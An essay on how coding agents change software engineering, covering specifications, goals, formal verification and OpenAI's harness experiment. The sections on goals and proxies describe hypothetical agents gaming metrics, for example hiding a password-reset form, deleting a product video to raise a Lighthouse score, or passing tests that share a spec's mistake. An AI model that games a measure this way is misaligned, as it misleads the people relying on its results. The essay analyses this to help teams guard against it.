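# How software engineering roles may change when AI agents write the code: specification, goal-setting and allocation of compute

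## How software teams worked before coding agents, and what the agents do

A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, writes code, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it has finished a task. Such agents came into wide use in 2025, and at the companies that use them most they now write much of the code. Software engineers used to spend a large part of their working time writing code by hand, so their job is changing, though how much it will change is still partly uncertain. People still specify what the software should do, set limits on the agents and check the results. They now also decide how much computing to allocate to each piece of work.

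### One feature in a conventional team

Suppose customers of an accounting software company keep asking for a way to export their invoices to a spreadsheet. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, describes the steps such a request would go through in the *Product Development Flow*, part of its published internal handbook.

The request first reaches a product manager, who decides which customer problems a team will work on. The product manager finds out whether the problem is real and common enough to matter, mostly by interviewing customers, with help from designers and user researchers. A designer then explores several solutions, and the group narrows them to one or two to test with users. Engineers review the proposals early to judge whether they could build them in a reasonable time. GitLab asks product managers and designers to stay at least two months ahead of the engineers,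 so that the engineers always have a well-understood problem ready to work on.

Next, an engineer plans the work by breaking the feature into pieces small enough to deliver within one planning period and giving each piece a weight, a rough estimate of its size. For the invoice export, one piece could be the button and another the code that produces the file. The engineer who picks up a piece works on a branch, a separate version of the product's code where changes affect nobody else, and writes tests along with the code. A test is a short program that runs part of the product and compares the result with the expected one. Here, a test might export three invoices and check that all three appear in the file.

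When the piece works, the engineer opens a pull request, which is a set of code changes proposed for merging into the product. Before the merge, a second engineer reads the changes and either comments on particular lines or approves them. This code review lets the team catch bugs before they reach the main branch. It also leaves a history of what changed and why, according to *About pull requests*, a page by the code-hosting site GitHub. At GitLab, a security engineer also looks at the risks and a technical writer reads the documentation, but neither review holds up the change. After the merge, the engineer tries the feature by hand in a staging copy of the product or in the live one. Many teams also have specialist testers. Once the feature is out, the product manager watches whether customers use it.

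GitLab says the stages are not a fixed sequence, and teams skip some when they are confident. For example, a bug that the product manager can reproduce goes straight to the engineers.

### Why firms planned by headcount

Taking this much care before anyone writes code makes sense if code takes a lot of work to write. An engineer who spends a week building the wrong export button could have spent it on something customers want, while a few more interviews take comparatively little time.

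Executives saw programmers as scarce. In the survey behind Stripe's *The Developer Coefficient* (2018), which covered more than 1,000 senior executives and more than 1,000 developers in five countries, the executives worried more about access to developers than about access to capital. The survey also estimated that the average developer spent more than 17 hours a week on maintenance, such as debugging and reworking old code. Stripe sells payment software to developers and had some reason to play up their importance, but firms' budgets also suggest that developers were scarce. According to GitLab's *Financial Planning & Analysis*, the company's board approves a plan every year that sets expenses by headcount and by vendor. The number of engineers on a team then largely determines how much it can build.

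The roadmap, a ranked list of what a team intends to build over the coming months, divides up those hours. GitLab's *Product Development Roles and Responsibilities* describes six layers of planning, from a one-year direction down to "atomic deliverables", pieces small enough for a single developer. Product, design and technical leads set the direction, and leads in the engineering division assign the pieces. Teams use the weights to judge how many pieces will fit, and GitLab's *Plan:Product Planning Engineering Team* describes doing so "with the knowledge that things take longer than you think". GitLab also has engineering managers set aside 40% of the time budget for technical items, such as upgrades to the frameworks the product is built on.

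### One run of a coding agent

Say the invoice export is live, and a customer reports that refunded invoices are missing from the file. An engineer describes the bug to a coding agent and asks for a fix. A typical run would go like this:

1. The software around the model assembles a prompt: general instructions, a list of tools the model may call, the limits on what it may touch, any standing rules for the project, and the engineer's request.
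2. The model responds with a tool call, for instance a command to search the project for the word "export". The software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again.
3. The next calls open the files that the search turned up. One of them contains a filter that lets through only invoices marked "paid".
4. The model edits the filter and adds a test with a refunded invoice in it.
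5. It runs the tests. One fails, because the code that adds up the totals now counts refunds as income. The error message goes into the prompt, and the model corrects the sum.
6. The tests pass. The agent commits the changes to a branch, opens a pull request with a description of the fix, and reports back.

Anthropic, which develops the agent Claude Code, groups these steps into three phases in *How Claude Code works*: gathering context, acting and verifying. The phases blend together, and answering a question about the code may require only the first. Anthropic defines the harness as the layer around the model that provides its tools and manages the information it receives. Engineers often use the word more broadly, for everything they build around a model to make it work reliably, including documents, enforced limits and feedback.

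In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Michael Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, describes the loop that the company's agent runs. The harness sends the prompt as text to the service that runs the model. The service translates the text into tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens from these, and the service turns them back into text for the harness. If that text is a tool call, the loop repeats, and if it is a message to the user, the loop stops.

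So a run ends when the model stops calling tools, and nothing in the loop itself establishes that the fix is right. The tests in step 5 provide some evidence, but only for the cases that a person or the agent chose to test. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of adding a like button, where the agent reads the code, makes the edit and runs the tests, and a person then checks the result by hand.

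The loop also makes agents more expensive, because every query contains the whole conversation so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth query contains 100,000 tokens, and all hundred queries contain about 5 million. In general, the total text sent grows with the square of the number of steps. Bolin points out that OpenAI avoids most of the extra work by caching. When a new prompt begins with exactly the old one, the computer can reuse its earlier calculations, so the computation needed to run the model grows roughly in line with the length of the conversation. Firms can therefore meter compute, the computing that agents use, in tokens or in money. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, GitHub charges for its own background agent based on the model and the number of tokens it processes, plus the machine time.

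A model's context window also limits how many tokens it can handle in one query, and a long run may fill the window. The harness then replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session can get lost when this happens, and advises people to put lasting rules in a file that loads every time.

### From autocomplete to agents that work unattended

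The first AI products in programmers' editors did none of this. GitHub previewed Copilot in 2021 as a tool that suggested the next few lines while a person typed, and the person stayed in charge of everything. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, programmers also began pasting in whole snippets from a chatbot.

In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for describing a program to an AI in ordinary language, accepting every change without reading it, pasting any error messages back in, and forgetting "that the code even exists". He had throwaway weekend projects in mind, but the term spread much further (Collins made it the word of the year for 2025), and people without training in programming began to publish applications built this way. Programmers objected, mainly because someone has to maintain the software afterwards. Simon Willison, a programmer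 who blogs about AI, told *Ars Technica* in March 2025 that vibe coding a production codebase was "clearly risky", since software engineers mostly change existing systems, where it matters whether people can understand the code. Professional use of agents involves the same tools, but someone defines what counts as correct and checks for it.

Agents that a professional supervises step by step arrived at about the same time; OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex in April 2025. A month later, GitHub unveiled an agent that works in the cloud and drafts pull requests while the developer does something else (Fernandez, 2025, *GitHub Unveils Copilot Coding Agent at Build 2025*). That October, GitHub extended the agent to pull requests that people had written. The agent puts its changes in a second pull request on top of the first, and the original stays unchanged until its owner merges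 them (GitHub, 2025, *Ask Copilot coding agent to make changes in any pull request*).

By January 2026, teams used AI to write code in enough different ways that people wanted a scale. The entrepreneur Dan Shapiro proposed one in *The Five Levels*, after watching dozens of companies try to use AI for coding. He modelled it on the levels of driving automation that the US road safety agency drew up in 2013. It has six levels, numbered from zero to five. The table follows the summary in Willison's (2026) note on Shapiro's post, also titled *The Five Levels*, and adds a detail at level 4 from Phoenix's *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*.

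| Level | Shapiro's name for it | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes the code, with suggested lines or snippets from a chatbot |
| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over unimportant and routine snippets, and reviews all of them |
| 2 | Junior developer | Programs together with the model and still reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Reviews code full time, while AI generates most of it |
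| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans, leaves for 12 hours, then looks at whether the tests pass |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Supplies specifications (statements of what the software must do) and reads no code |

The top level is named after factories that run with the lights off because robots do not need to see. When Shapiro wrote, a handful of people worked this way, in teams of fewer than five. Willison had met one of these teams, later revealed to be a group at the security company StrongDM, and found what it had built in a few months very convincing.

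Shapiro's scale is one observer's impression. Phoenix, a developer who sells a book on building with agents, argues from experience that better models alone don't move everyone up the scale. On a codebase with strict automatic checks, Phoenix works at level 4, sending out agents in the evening and looking at the results in the morning. On a client's old code, where tests are unreliable and one person holds much of the knowledge, Phoenix drops back to level 2 with the same model. If this is typical, a single company will work at several levels at once.

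Addy Osmani, a director at Google, which also sells coding agents, makes a simpler distinction in *The future of agentic coding* (2026). Osmani calls a developer who steers one agent in real time a conductor, and one who sets tasks for several agents and comes back later an orchestrator. For the invoice export, a conductor would build the file-producing code with the agent, then the button, then the tests, and would be busy nearly the whole time. An orchestrator would give each of the three jobs to a different agent, then review the three pull requests and fit them together. The effort shifts to describing the tasks well and checking the results. Agents that edit the same files get in each other's way, a problem that managers of human teams know, and for now the orchestrator has to divide the work to prevent it.

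How quickly developers have moved from one style to the other is hard to establish. In January 2026 Osmani expected both to continue, often with the same person using both on the same day. In a later piece, *The Code Agent Orchestra*, he writes that the single-assistant model "has been replaced", at least among the most productive developers, but this seems to be an impression of leading developers rather than a count of how most people work. The tools have clearly changed. Osmani (2026) writes in *The Factory Model* that agents can run unattended for thirty minutes to several hours, and increasingly for days.

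By late 2026, running unattended had become a standard setting for coding agents. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now starts by default in a mode where a classifier sorts actions into safe and risky and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the developer. GitHub lets its cloud agent start on a schedule or whenever someone files an issue, though each session must end within 59 minutes. Code that no human reads remains less common. *Dark Factory*, from Tessl, which sells tools for agents, describes it as real for a few tiny teams and "contested as a general model".

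If an agent can produce the invoice export in an afternoon, hours of programming no longer limit what a firm can build. Osmani thinks the new limit is verification, knowing with confidence that the output is correct. *The Conductor Developer*, an essay on the software engineer Martin Fowler's site, recounts expecting the bottleneck to move to a later phase such as verification, then concluding that it is human attention itself. Either way, much of the conventional team's process existed to protect programming time, which is no longer so scarce.

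## How people tell agents what to build, from specifications to goals

People direct coding agents in roughly three ways: with a task, a specification or a goal. A task names a change in a sentence or two. A specification states what the software must and must not do, usually with acceptance criteria, the conditions the work must meet to count as done. A goal sets an outcome to reach or a quantity to improve, and the agent works out the tasks. Each leaves different decisions to the agent, and an agent can satisfy any of them exactly and still produce something nobody wanted.

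### Password reset as a task, a specification and a goal

Suppose the company that makes the accounting software wants to let customers reset forgotten passwords. An engineer could type "add password reset". The agent would probably build a form that emails the customer a link, and it would decide things the engineer hadn't specified, such as how long the link works, whether it works twice, and whether a thief who is already logged in stays logged in after the reset. A link that never expires would satisfy the request. So would a form that answers "we have no account with this address", which lets a stranger find out who the company's customers are by trying different addresses.

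Amazon's guidance for its coding tool Kiro has a similar example, "Add auth to this API", which leaves open who may use which parts of the system and what happens when a login expires. Agents often fill such gaps with their own assumptions and have trouble noticing that information is missing, according to *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), which collects 40 practices for writing specifications. Wording matters too. The team of one practitioner interviewed for the framework writes "must" instead of "should" because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

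A specification for the password reset might explain who needs it and why, and then list criteria like these:

- Given a registered address, when someone requests a reset, then the system emails a link that works once and expires after 30 minutes.
- Given an unregistered address, the page shows the same message as for a registered one.
- After a reset, the old password stops working and all open sessions end.
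- The system sends at most five links an hour to any one account.
- Out of scope: resets by text message, and any change to the login page.

The agent still chooses how to store the links, which library sends the email and how to word the messages. It could meet every criterion and still let a stranger find out who is a customer by timing the server's responses, if the server takes a second longer to respond when it has an email to send. The fourth criterion is itself a mistake. An agent that implemented it as written would let anyone leave an account's owner without a working link for half an hour by requesting five links for that account, and repeat this every hour.

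An engineer who sets a goal describes a result instead. The goal might be to raise the share of customers who log in within ten minutes of starting a password reset from 70% to 90%, without changing the expiry time or the password rules. The agent can spend at most $300 on tokens, and it stops when the share has stayed above 90% for a week or the money runs out. The agent decides what to work on. It might find that the emails land in spam folders, or that the link breaks on some phones, and fix whichever matters more. It might also reach 90% by making the form harder to find, so that only the most determined customers start a reset.

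### Spec-driven development, step by step

Toolmakers call working from a written specification "spec-driven development". *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) defines it as development governed by the specification rather than by the conversation with the agent. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that software engineers have wanted specifications to come before code for five decades, but specifications took a lot of work to write and went out of date as the software changed. Writing one now takes less work, because agents read ordinary language and can draft a specification in minutes. Agarwal and colleagues found specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories. Almost all date from 2025 or later, though a single app generator accounts for nearly 14,000 of them.

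GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro both produce a series of text files describing a feature before the agent writes any code. For the password reset, the first file would hold the requirements, which the agent drafts from the engineer's one-paragraph description. Spec Kit's template has room for a user story (who wants the feature and why), acceptance scenarios in the form "given, when, then", edge cases, functional requirements, the main things the software deals with, success criteria and assumptions. Under edge cases, the agent might ask what should happen when a customer requests two links and clicks the older one. The engineer corrects the draft until it describes the right feature.

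The agent then writes a design based on the requirements and the existing code: a database table for the links, a function that creates them, two new pages, and a connection to the company's existing email service. A third file breaks the design into an ordered list of tasks, starting with the table because everything else depends on it. A team can require a person or another agent to approve each file before the agent continues. Then the agent writes the code, one task at a time, and someone checks the result against the acceptance criteria. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, including eight who build tools for this method. Nearly all 21 relied mainly on tests that agents had written.

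Actual practice is looser than this. Most users of the tools, as opposed to their builders, reserve specifications for large features and skip them for bugs and one-off scripts. One said that there was no time for "the whole flow" when making an urgent repair to a live product. Agarwal and colleagues also examined 266 active repositories and estimate that 82% of the specifications in them describe new features. About 78% contain implementation details (names of functions, data structures, library versions), although Spec Kit tells users to leave these out. Some users include them on purpose when they expect the agent to get a step wrong or when it lacks information about the company's internal systems.

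People also read less of the specifications than the method assumes. Most tool users read them only in part or had other agents review them. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) found prompts as short as "you can write the spec" in student projects. Spec Kit also has the agent draft the specification, but the developer is supposed to review it. If nobody does, the same agent may write the specification, the code and the tests, so a misunderstanding at the start ends up in all three. The tests then pass because they contain the same mistake as the code.

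After a feature ships, its specification starts to go out of date. In the 266 repositories, 81.5% of specification files had a single recorded commit, so nobody had updated them. Some teams deliberately leave old files unchanged as a record and write a new one for each change. Others revise one file per feature as the product changes, and a few throw the specification away once the code exists.

Most practitioners said that specifications made agents more reliable and reduced debugging and rework. But they couldn't separate this from the improvement in models over the same months, and one team wrote on Reddit that after months of using specifications "we couldn't prove it improved the code". Some people also found out what they wanted by reading the agent's draft, a benefit that depends less on the model. The draft showed them how the agent had interpreted their request and what they had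 not yet decided.

### How much specification pays for itself

Engineers who skip the specification for a small job are judging that writing one would take more effort than it would save. An essay published by O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books, divides the total effort into writing the specification and dealing with a result that isn't what the person meant, which includes reviewing it, explaining again and rerunning the tests. A more detailed specification takes more effort to write but reduces the later work. The essay argues that the total is usually lowest with a moderately detailed specification.

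In a made-up example, each round of correction to the password reset takes 20 minutes. "Add password reset" takes one minute to type but leads to four rounds, for a total of 81 minutes. The five criteria take 30 minutes to write and leave one round, for a total of 50. Automated scenarios for every conceivable case take three hours to write and leave nothing to correct, for a total of 180. Total time is lowest at the point where one more minute of writing saves one minute of correction.

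The best level of detail also depends on the kind of work. For a small, well-bounded task, the essay recommends stating the goal, a few examples, what is out of scope and clear acceptance criteria. Routine work, such as connecting two systems or converting data, is worth specifying in more detail because it is easy to describe and test. For exploratory work, the essay suggests giving less detail, setting boundaries such as what must not happen and which decisions still need a person, but leaving the outcome open. Chains of agents need the most detail because each agent treats the previous one's output as correct, so a small misreading can grow along the way.

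More text can also do harm. An agent whose context contains old plans, outdated examples and current requirements may try to obey all of them. The essay therefore suggests deleting the parts of a specification that the code has made redundant and keeping what code expresses badly, such as business reasons and safety constraints. It also points out that reviewing the specification takes work. A second agent can reduce that work by looking for contradictions and for ways to pass the written criteria while violating the intent.

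This argument comes from experience, and no measurements support the curve as a whole. Smékal (2026) measured one part of it in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*. The experiment used five bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, each described in twelve ways, from a full specification in Spec Kit's format to the bare output of a failing test. The model Kimi K3 attempted every version 15 times at each of three levels of thinking effort, for a total of 2,700 runs. Cutting the full specification down to a user story raised token cost by 29.7%. With only five tasks, the figure is imprecise (the 90% interval runs from 5% to 59%), and the increase ranged from 13% on one task to 115% on another.

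Of the template's sections, only the acceptance scenarios made a measurable difference on their own. Without them, the agent needed 7% more steps. Removing the success criteria, which state the same requirements in general terms, had no clear effect, so the benefit seems to come from concrete cases. The descriptions had no measurable effect on how often the agent fixed the bug, but it solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so a better description had almost no room to improve the results.

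The savings in Smékal's experiment are also small in dollar terms. A run typically cost about $0.12 at low effort and $0.56 at the highest, so a 30% saving is at most about 17 cents, less than it costs to have a person write a specification. If specifications pay for themselves on jobs of this size, it must be by saving people time on review and correction, which the experiment did not measure.

Larger jobs leave more room for improvement. In *SpecFirst* (2026), one agent wrote down how a program should behave, including the edge cases, before another agent wrote the program from scratch. Across 200 programs, the average share of tests passed rose with all four models, by 7% to 21% in relative terms. With GPT-5.5, the share of programs that passed at least 90% of their tests rose from 5.5% to 16.5%. One of the programs was gomplate, an existing command-line tool, so an agent only had to record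 how it already behaved, whereas somebody has to decide how a new feature should behave.

### Executable and formal specifications

A criterion becomes executable when someone writes a program to check it. For the 30-minute rule, a test could create an account, request a link, move the clock forward 31 minutes, open the link and check that the system rejects it. The test checks the same thing every time and doesn't get tired, as the O'Reilly essay notes. But it covers only one account at one moment, so it would miss a link that starts working again after a day.

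Formal methods aim to cover every case. Wayne (2019), in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, distinguishes formal specification, the study of how to write precise and unambiguous specifications, from formal verification, the study of how to prove things correct. The expiry rule could become this statement:

*For every link t and every time u: if the system accepts t at time u, then u − issued(t) ≤ 30 minutes.*

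A proof of this would rule out the link that works again after a day. Yet a system that rejects every link also satisfies the statement. To exclude such a system, the engineer must also state that the system accepts every unused link within its 30 minutes. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) gives the extreme case, a rule whose entire content is "true". Every program satisfies it, and proof-checking software accepts it without a warning.

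Ma, Mikek and colleagues (*SWE-Proof*, 2026) tested how much a formal specification helps an agent. Two thirds of them work at Amazon's AI labs. They wrote formal specifications for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and gave the problems to Claude Opus 4.8. In one problem, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram because it computed the frame from too few points. The specification requires every point to lie inside the frame and each side of the frame to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, a frame that was far too large would satisfy the specification.

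When the agent had only the problem report, its fixes passed the benchmark's hidden tests 85% of the time. After other models searched for inputs on which each fix behaved differently from the known correct one, only 58% of the problems still counted as solved. When the agent had to write its own formal specification and prove its fix against it, its pass rate on the hidden tests stayed at about 85%. When it received a correct formal specification, the rate rose to about 95%, and nearly all of those fixes also passed formal verification.

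Ma and colleagues also tried correct specifications in structured English. The agent passed the tests on 98% of problems, but survived the search for differences on only 80%. They conclude that English does not close the gap that tests leave, though by their own figures it closed a good part of it, since 80% is far better than 58%. Some of the gain with either kind of specification came from revealing which functions to change. They also built the correct specifications using the known fix, which nobody has at the start of a real job, so 95% is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction for real work.

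The agent's own specifications were the weak point. Only 56% passed an audit, and those that failed usually covered too few of the functions involved. For the password reset, such a specification might define exactly when the link expires but omit the open sessions. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) found that models can fail to formally specify a program even when they can write it. Of the 187 tasks for which GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a wrong specification, it solved 153 correctly in Python.

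Proofs have become much easier to produce. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and a company named Theorem announced on October 22 that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. The specifications cover every input under 64 megabytes, not just those a fuzz test tries. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof, and found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including some that let certain inputs overflow the program's memory.

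The property that Claude proved is narrow. For 239 entry points, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, inside a model of one type of chip and the Linux system (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026)). Attackers often exploit memory errors, so the proof is very useful, but it doesn't show that the output is right. A library for unpacking compressed files could return an empty file every time and still never crash. "Does not crash" is also unusually easy to specify, because the fuzz tests already existed and it means the same for every library, whereas "resets passwords properly" means something different at every company.

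Once a machine has checked a proof, any remaining error is most likely to be in the statement that was proved. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a formal verification firm, describe two gaps that a proof checker cannot detect. First, the formal model may not match the code. When researchers asked Claude for a formal specification of etcd, a widely used database, it returned more or less the textbook version of the algorithm etcd uses, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Second, the specification may not match what anyone wanted. In another example, a model had to formalize the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). It declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a provable theorem.

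The software that a verified program runs on can also have bugs. One programmer fuzzed a file-compression program that had been verified in the proof language Lean, and found a memory bug in Lean's runtime (kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification, but gets little confidence from hearing that a system is formally verified, because people use the term to mean so many different things (*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*).

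If agents write both the specifications and the proofs, people still have to judge whether a specification describes what they want. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026), written after two roundtables with researchers and practitioners in Singapore and New York, calls this judgment the defining human skill. It argues that engineers need to understand formal specifications well enough to evaluate them, but don't need to become experts in formal methods.

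### The objection that code already states the intent

A specification precise enough to exclude every wrong program starts to resemble a program, so some engineers doubt that the extra document is worth having. In his *Fragments* notes of March 16, Fowler (2026) responds to Ankit Jain, who thinks that people should define acceptance criteria instead of writing or reviewing code. Fowler and Birgitta Böckeler, who has written about spec-driven development, are both uneasy with the idea that the code doesn't matter. Fowler writes that when he works at his best, the code "clearly and precisely captures my intent", and changing it is easier than explaining the change to a chatbot. He finds "given, when, then" specifications in natural language wordy and ambiguous. He values tests as a way to understand what a system does, but thinks they need a better form of expression.

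Others hold nearly the opposite view. Amazon's Kiro guidance describes the engineer's job as "writing intent". Thomas Dohmke, who ran GitHub until August 2025, argues that when machines produce most of the code, the specifications and reasoning behind the code matter more than the code itself, according to Taktile's *From writing code to writing companies*. Amazon and Dohmke each have a product to sell based on this view, and Dohmke's new company has raised $60 million.

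Code states precisely what a program does, including its mistakes. In one invoice export, the filter let through only invoices marked "paid", which wrongly left out refunds. The code didn't show whether someone had meant to exclude refunds or had forgotten them, but a single line in a specification would have. Code is also a poor place to record what a team has decided not to build.

Fowler's point is strongest for code that a person wrote or read closely. When an agent writes the code and nobody reads it, the code reflects the agent's interpretation of the request, and the person's intent has to be recorded somewhere else. Still, the evidence supports his complaint about natural language. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, correct specifications in English let through wrong fixes that formal ones caught. The engineers who fill their specifications with function names and data structures also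 seem to find plain prose too vague. The O'Reilly essay partly supports Fowler's view. If a codebase has explicit names, strict types and helpful error messages, an agent can read most of the rules from the code, and the specification can be limited to the reasons and limits that the code doesn't show.

### Goals, and agents that choose their own tasks

Coding agents now have commands for working towards a goal. In Claude Code, the user types "/goal" followed by a condition, for example that all tests in a certain folder pass. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains what happens next. The agent starts working at once. Each time it would normally stop and hand back control, a smaller and faster model reads the condition and the conversation so far, and gives one of three verdicts:

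- If the condition is not yet met, the agent continues, with the smaller model's reason as guidance.
- If the condition is met, the goal ends.
- If the condition looks impossible to satisfy, the goal ends and the harness records a failure.

A second model, separate from the one doing the work, determines when the work is done. It can't run commands or open files and is limited to what the agent has displayed in the conversation, so the user has to choose a condition that the agent's output can demonstrate. Anthropic recommends specifying one measurable end state, a way to prove it has been reached, and any constraints on how to get there, such as leaving other test files alone. The user can also limit the number of turns or the time, and can check how many tokens the goal has used so far. OpenAI's Codex has a command with the same name.

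Most of Anthropic's examples are still large tasks with a clear end, like moving every part of a program to a new version of a library. A person chooses the task and leaves the steps to the agent. Anthropic also describes loops in which the agent picks up new tasks without a person assigning each one. In one loop, the agent checks a chat channel for bug reports every hour and must keep going until it has handled and replied to every report it found. For each fix, it explores three solutions in parallel, and another agent judges them.

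The Taktile essay goes further and imagines engineers telling agents that users should never be able to overwhelm the system, rather than asking for a rate limiter, a component that restricts how many requests each user can send. It cites Paperclip, a tool released in March 2026 in which the user sets up a "company" of agents with roles, goals and budgets, and acts as its board. The essay is enthusiastic about this direction but reports no results from a product built this way.

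A well-documented case of an agent choosing its own tasks comes from mathematics. In August 2026, a small team at Anthropic asked Claude to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, so that a computer could check it. Human mathematicians had been working on the same task since 2024. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude finished in 11 days, working largely autonomously, and wrote 13 million lines of Lean and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents chose what to prove next using a graph they kept of which statements depended on which others. Anthropic adds that the graph let many agents work in parallel and made up for what individual agents forgot.

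The project suited this way of working unusually well. The theorem fits in one sentence: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. A mathematician can check in minutes that the Lean version states the same thing, and once Lean accepts the proof, the goal is met. Few software products have a goal that short, or one that a computer can check completely.

### When the measure and the aim come apart

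For most products, the real aim is something like "customers can get back into their accounts without trouble", which nobody can measure directly. The team instead gives the agent a proxy, a number that usually rises and falls with the aim.

Suppose 1,000 customers forget their password in a month. All of them start a reset and 700 succeed, so the measure is 70%. If the agent repairs the emails and 900 succeed, the measure rises to 90% and 200 more people get in. If it hides the form in a menu instead, perhaps only 500 people start a reset and 450 succeed. The measure is again 90%, but 250 fewer people get in than at the start. Normally the percentage and the number of people who get in rise together, because a team that wants more successful resets does things like repairing emails. An agent that looks for any change that raises the percentage will also find some that don't help more people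 get in.

The team could divide by all customers who fail to log in, whether or not they start a reset. The agent could still find other ways to improve the number without helping customers. It could make the page suggest opening a second account, so that the customer is logged in within ten minutes but has none of their invoices. Each new limit rules out only a method that somebody has thought of. A second measure that must not get worse, such as the number of messages to customer support, can catch some of the others. A cap on attempts limits cost and also helps with this problem, because the longer an agent searches, the more likely it is to find a change that improves only the number.

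One of Anthropic's examples of a goal is to get a homepage's Lighthouse score to 90 or above and stop after five tries. Lighthouse is a Google tool that scores web pages on speed and other qualities. An agent could reach 90 by loading images more efficiently. It could also remove the product video, which would speed up the page but might reduce sales. The goal allows both, so the person who set it has to either rule out removing content beforehand or check what changed afterwards.

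Even the Fermat project had a number that tracked progress imperfectly. The running total of proved theorems dropped on the seventh day, although Claude had lost no work, because the total counted only theorems that the final proof depended on, and the agents had rearranged those dependencies (Anthropic). By the end, Claude had proved about 800 statements that the final proof didn't use. The imperfect count did no harm because the goal was to prove the final theorem, and the total was only a way to follow the work. If the goal had been to prove as many theorems as possible, an agent could have raised the total without limit by proving that 1 + 1 = 2, that 1 + 2 = 3, and so on.

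## Guardrails and the working environment of agents

A specification or a goal covers a single task. Some requirements apply to every task, for example that the product should never wait indefinitely for another company's server. To avoid repeating these in every specification, engineers put them into the harness, along with the tools an agent can use and the limits on what it may do. Building the harness has become a job in itself, called harness engineering. In *Harness engineering*, Ryan Lopopolo (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, describes the experiment that made the term popular.

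### A product with no hand-written code

Lopopolo's team started in late August 2025 with an empty repository (the place where a project keeps its files and their history) and a rule that people would write no code. In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, a later podcast interview, Lopopolo explains that the team was looking for ways to sell agents to businesses, and he thought such agents should be able to do everything he did. If he couldn't write code, he could only do his job by getting the agent to do it.

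OpenAI's agent Codex wrote a desktop application, along with the tests, internal tools, documentation and the first version of Codex's own instructions. Three engineers directed the work, and the team has since grown to seven. After five months, the repository contained about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The application has hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers.

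Lopopolo puts the rate at 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. Each pull request averaged about 670 lines, so each engineer was responsible for more than 2,000 new lines a day on average. Nobody can read that much code closely for months. The team gradually handed nearly all review to other agents, and people now do most of their reviewing after the merge, on a sample of the changes.

The team estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, which implies about four years for the same engineers. The estimate comes from the people who did the work, and nobody built the product by hand for comparison. The million lines are also weak evidence of how much the team achieved, since they include documentation and internal tools, and a longer program isn't necessarily better.

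### What failed first

Lopopolo told Latent Space that for the first month and a half, the work went ten times slower than if he had written the code himself. Early models could not assemble a whole feature, and Codex had few tools and little structure. Rephrasing the request rarely helped. The engineers broke each feature into smaller pieces, had Codex build those, and asked what was missing from its environment. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), based on another interview, reports that whenever the agent asked Lopopolo to do the same thing twice, he built a tool so that the agent could do it alone.

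The team's first set of standing instructions was one long file, and it failed for several reasons. It left less room in the context window for the task and the code. It marked so many things as important that the agent couldn't tell which rules mattered. People stopped updating it, and a single long file is hard to check automatically for outdated rules.

The quality of the code also slipped. Codex copies patterns already in the repository, including bad ones, so clumsy solutions soon spread. When a third engineer joined, pull requests came in faster than the team could review them. The engineers began spending every Friday removing what they called "AI slop", but this was unsustainable because the amount to remove grew with the amount of code.

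At first, the agent that had written a change accepted every comment from the agent reviewing it, and some pull requests went back and forth without settling. The team told the reviewing agents to lean towards merging, and allowed the writing agents to postpone or reject comments.

### The parts of OpenAI's harness

A file of about 100 lines replaced the long manual. It is mostly an index to a folder in the repository that holds design decisions, specifications, plans and their progress, a list of known shortcuts, and a quality grade for each part of the product. An agent working on the invoice export would read the index, then only the page on invoices. Automatic checks confirm that the documents are up to date and link to each other correctly. A scheduled agent also looks for descriptions that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to correct them.

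The documents have to be in the repository because Codex can use only what it can reach. If the engineers settle a design question in a chat channel, the agent lacks that information, as would someone who joins the team three months later. The team therefore even wrote down who the customers are and what it wants to achieve over the next 12 months.

The code for each business area, such as invoices, is divided into the same layers in a fixed order: data types, settings, data storage, business logic, the code that runs it, and the screens. The order determines which layers may depend on which. Code for the invoice screen may use the business logic that adds up an invoice, but the business logic may not use code from the screen, because changing a button could then alter the totals. Services that every area needs, such as login, enter through one fixed connection. A linter, a program that inspects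 code without running it, rejects any change that breaks these rules.

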